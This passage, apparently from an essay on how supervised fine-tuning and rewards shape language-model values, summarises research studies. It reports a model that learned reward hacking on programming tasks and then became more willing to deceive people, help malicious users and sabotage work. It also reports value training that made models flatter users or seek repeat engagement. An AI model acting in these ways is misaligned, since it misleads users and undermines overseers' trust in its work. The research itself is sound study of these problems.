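Some later results also support the importance of examples. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) compared finished Gemini models with versions that had only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The two groups behaved very similarly on safety tests, though the team doesn't claim this holds for other companies' models. Rewards may still have played a part, because fine-tuning examples can come from earlier models that learned from rewards.

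Results from a smaller open model are more mixed. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, by Sun, Conmy and Engels, found that safety-related values became stronger during supervised fine-tuning and weaker during DPO. They could predict the DPO changes fairly well from the training data alone. But according to MATS, a research training programme, most of the change came from the model refusing fewer requests. A test that seems to measure many values may therefore pick up one simple tendency.

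### Learning a belief from reactions to a late bus

Fine-tuning can also affect behaviour that the training examples never show. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) based their experiment on the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory of depression. According to Beck, a core belief such as "I am incapable" affects what a person notices, how they explain events and whether they try.

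The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write sets of about 343 short reactions to everyday situations, such as a late bus. Each set reflected one of six beliefs: that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the three opposites. The reactions rarely stated the belief, and a word naming it appeared in at most 1.2% of them.

Researchers trained ten models on one set of examples at a time, then had them choose among six replies to new situations. Some questions were about things the training hadn't covered, such as how the model would cope or why something had happened. Before training, the models chose the reply matching a given belief a sixth of the time, on average. After training on that belief, they chose it 31% to 41% of the time. Training on neutral reactions didn't have this effect.

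The training also affected answers to factual questions. Models trained on the "incapable" reactions were more likely to answer "I don't know" than models trained on the "capable" ones, even though both could answer about the same number of questions correctly. On questions that both answered correctly when they had to choose, the "incapable" models answered "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often.

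This resembles Rigoli's untested idea that a person might infer "respecting tradition" from several things they have learned to like, since the model seems to have acquired a general belief from many particular reactions. The researchers also found a pattern of internal activity for each belief. Adding that pattern at one layer of a model without this training produced up to 30–60% of the shift that training did. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, likewise found that training on a narrow subject leaves a general bias in a model's activity, from which researchers can identify the subject.

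But the shift may be less like a human belief than it seems. For one model, the researchers measured its preference for each reply when the question described no particular situation, then subtracted that baseline. This reduced the shift from 22 points to 6.1, and what remained no longer matched the trained belief. The model had mostly come to prefer certain kinds of statement regardless of the situation. The researchers didn't test whether contrary evidence would change these preferences.

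The size of the shift also depended on how the sentences were presented. The same sentences produced a shift of 22 points when the models learned them as their own replies, 16.5 when they were the thoughts of someone called Sam, and 11.2 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. The models learned the worksheet sentences about as well as the others, or better.

### The same shortcut with and without permission

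Presentation has an even more striking effect in reward hacking, which means earning a high reward through shortcuts the designers didn't intend, without properly doing the task. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it learns to reward hack. They gave a model information about such shortcuts, then trained it with rewards on some of the company's real programming tasks.

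The model learned to take the shortcuts. It also became more willing to deceive people, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage work, none of which had been part of the tasks. Ordinary safety training afterwards improved its behaviour in conversations, but problems remained when it carried out tasks on its own.

The researchers then repeated the training with instructions that presented the shortcuts as acceptable. The model still learned to take them, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared.

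This difference is hard to explain by counting repetitions. In both versions, the model was rewarded many times for the same kind of shortcut. If each rewarded shortcut added a fixed weight to "cheating", both versions should have become about equally inclined to cheat elsewhere.

A more plausible explanation is that the instructions changed which concept the training strengthened. An assistant that takes the shortcut without permission is behaving like one that cheats when it can, but if the instructions allow the shortcut, it is behaving like one that does what it has been told is fine. This is similar to blocking, in which a rat learns little about a light because a noise already predicts the shock. In the same way, permission already accounts for the shortcut, so training would do less to strengthen a general tendency to cheat.

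The commenter could accept this and say that whichever concept is active gains weight, and that this concept is "following instructions" when the model has permission. That may be right, but then we can't predict the result from the number of experiences without also knowing how the learner represents them.

Removing examples can also have less effect than their number would suggest. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* reports that filtering examples of an unwanted trait out of fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly. The team considers seven possible reasons. The filter might miss some examples, but models can also pick up traits from text that never mentions them.

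Training a model to behave well in some situations can also improve its behaviour in others. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and caution. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 other tests than a model that had the same amount of ordinary training, with an average improvement of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse on three.

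In another version, the added conversations were all about health, and the model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and reward hacking. So rewards can have broad effects on a model's dispositions when they directly concern those dispositions. The popular datasets in Value Drifts mostly didn't provide rewards of this kind.

### What counts as a value in a network

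A disposition has to last to count as a value. If a rat keeps working for a light that no longer leads to anything else it wants, that is evidence the rat values the light. A language model passes this test too easily, because developers usually fix its parameters before people use it. Its dispositions last without reward because nothing is changing them.

A better test is whether a disposition appears in new situations and persists under pressure to change. The beliefs from the first-person reactions partly pass, because the models kept between 44% and 88% of the shift when they played an ordinary assistant instead of the person in the training. The OpenAI model also partly passes, since it behaved better than the comparison model after both were trained further on harmful medical answers. Value Drifts provides less evidence here because it measured opinions rather than actions.

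A disposition that passes these tests needn't be part of a single overall character. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI models on many tests of good behaviour and found an average correlation of only 0.11 between tests. This was higher than chance would produce, but a model's honesty in one test still predicted little about its behaviour in most others.

The separation between training and use also limits the comparison with animals. A rat that presses a lever and gets nothing can learn from that immediately. A language model can adapt to what it reads in a conversation, but its parameters stay the same, and the next conversation starts without that experience unless someone supplies it again. Learning from context also seems to work differently from fine-tuning. *Comparing the learning dynamics of in-context learning and fine-tuning in language models* found that models rely more on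 what they learned in pretraining when they learn from context, while fine-tuning suppresses features of the input that don't matter for the task.

A language model also has no equivalent of hunger that could make a reward less attractive, so researchers can't copy the experiment in which rats became ill from sugar water. They could train a model to seek a signal that leads to a reward, separately train it to avoid the reward, and then test whether it finds new ways to get the signal. But the second training would change the same parameters that store its preference for the signal, so a negative result would be hard to interpret.

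That problem comes from how networks learn. In standard training, the algorithm calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the result, then adjusts all the parameters together. Some methods, including the one in the first-person experiment, freeze the original parameters and train a small added set. GRPO also gives every word of an answer credit for the same final reward, including words that didn't contribute to the success. As with the baby who hums before getting juice, coincidences should tend to cancel out over many answers, but things that always occur together won't.

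Training a model for one value can change others. Arora, Schluter and colleagues, in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behavior*, found that teaching models certain values can make them more likely to flatter users or to keep users coming back.
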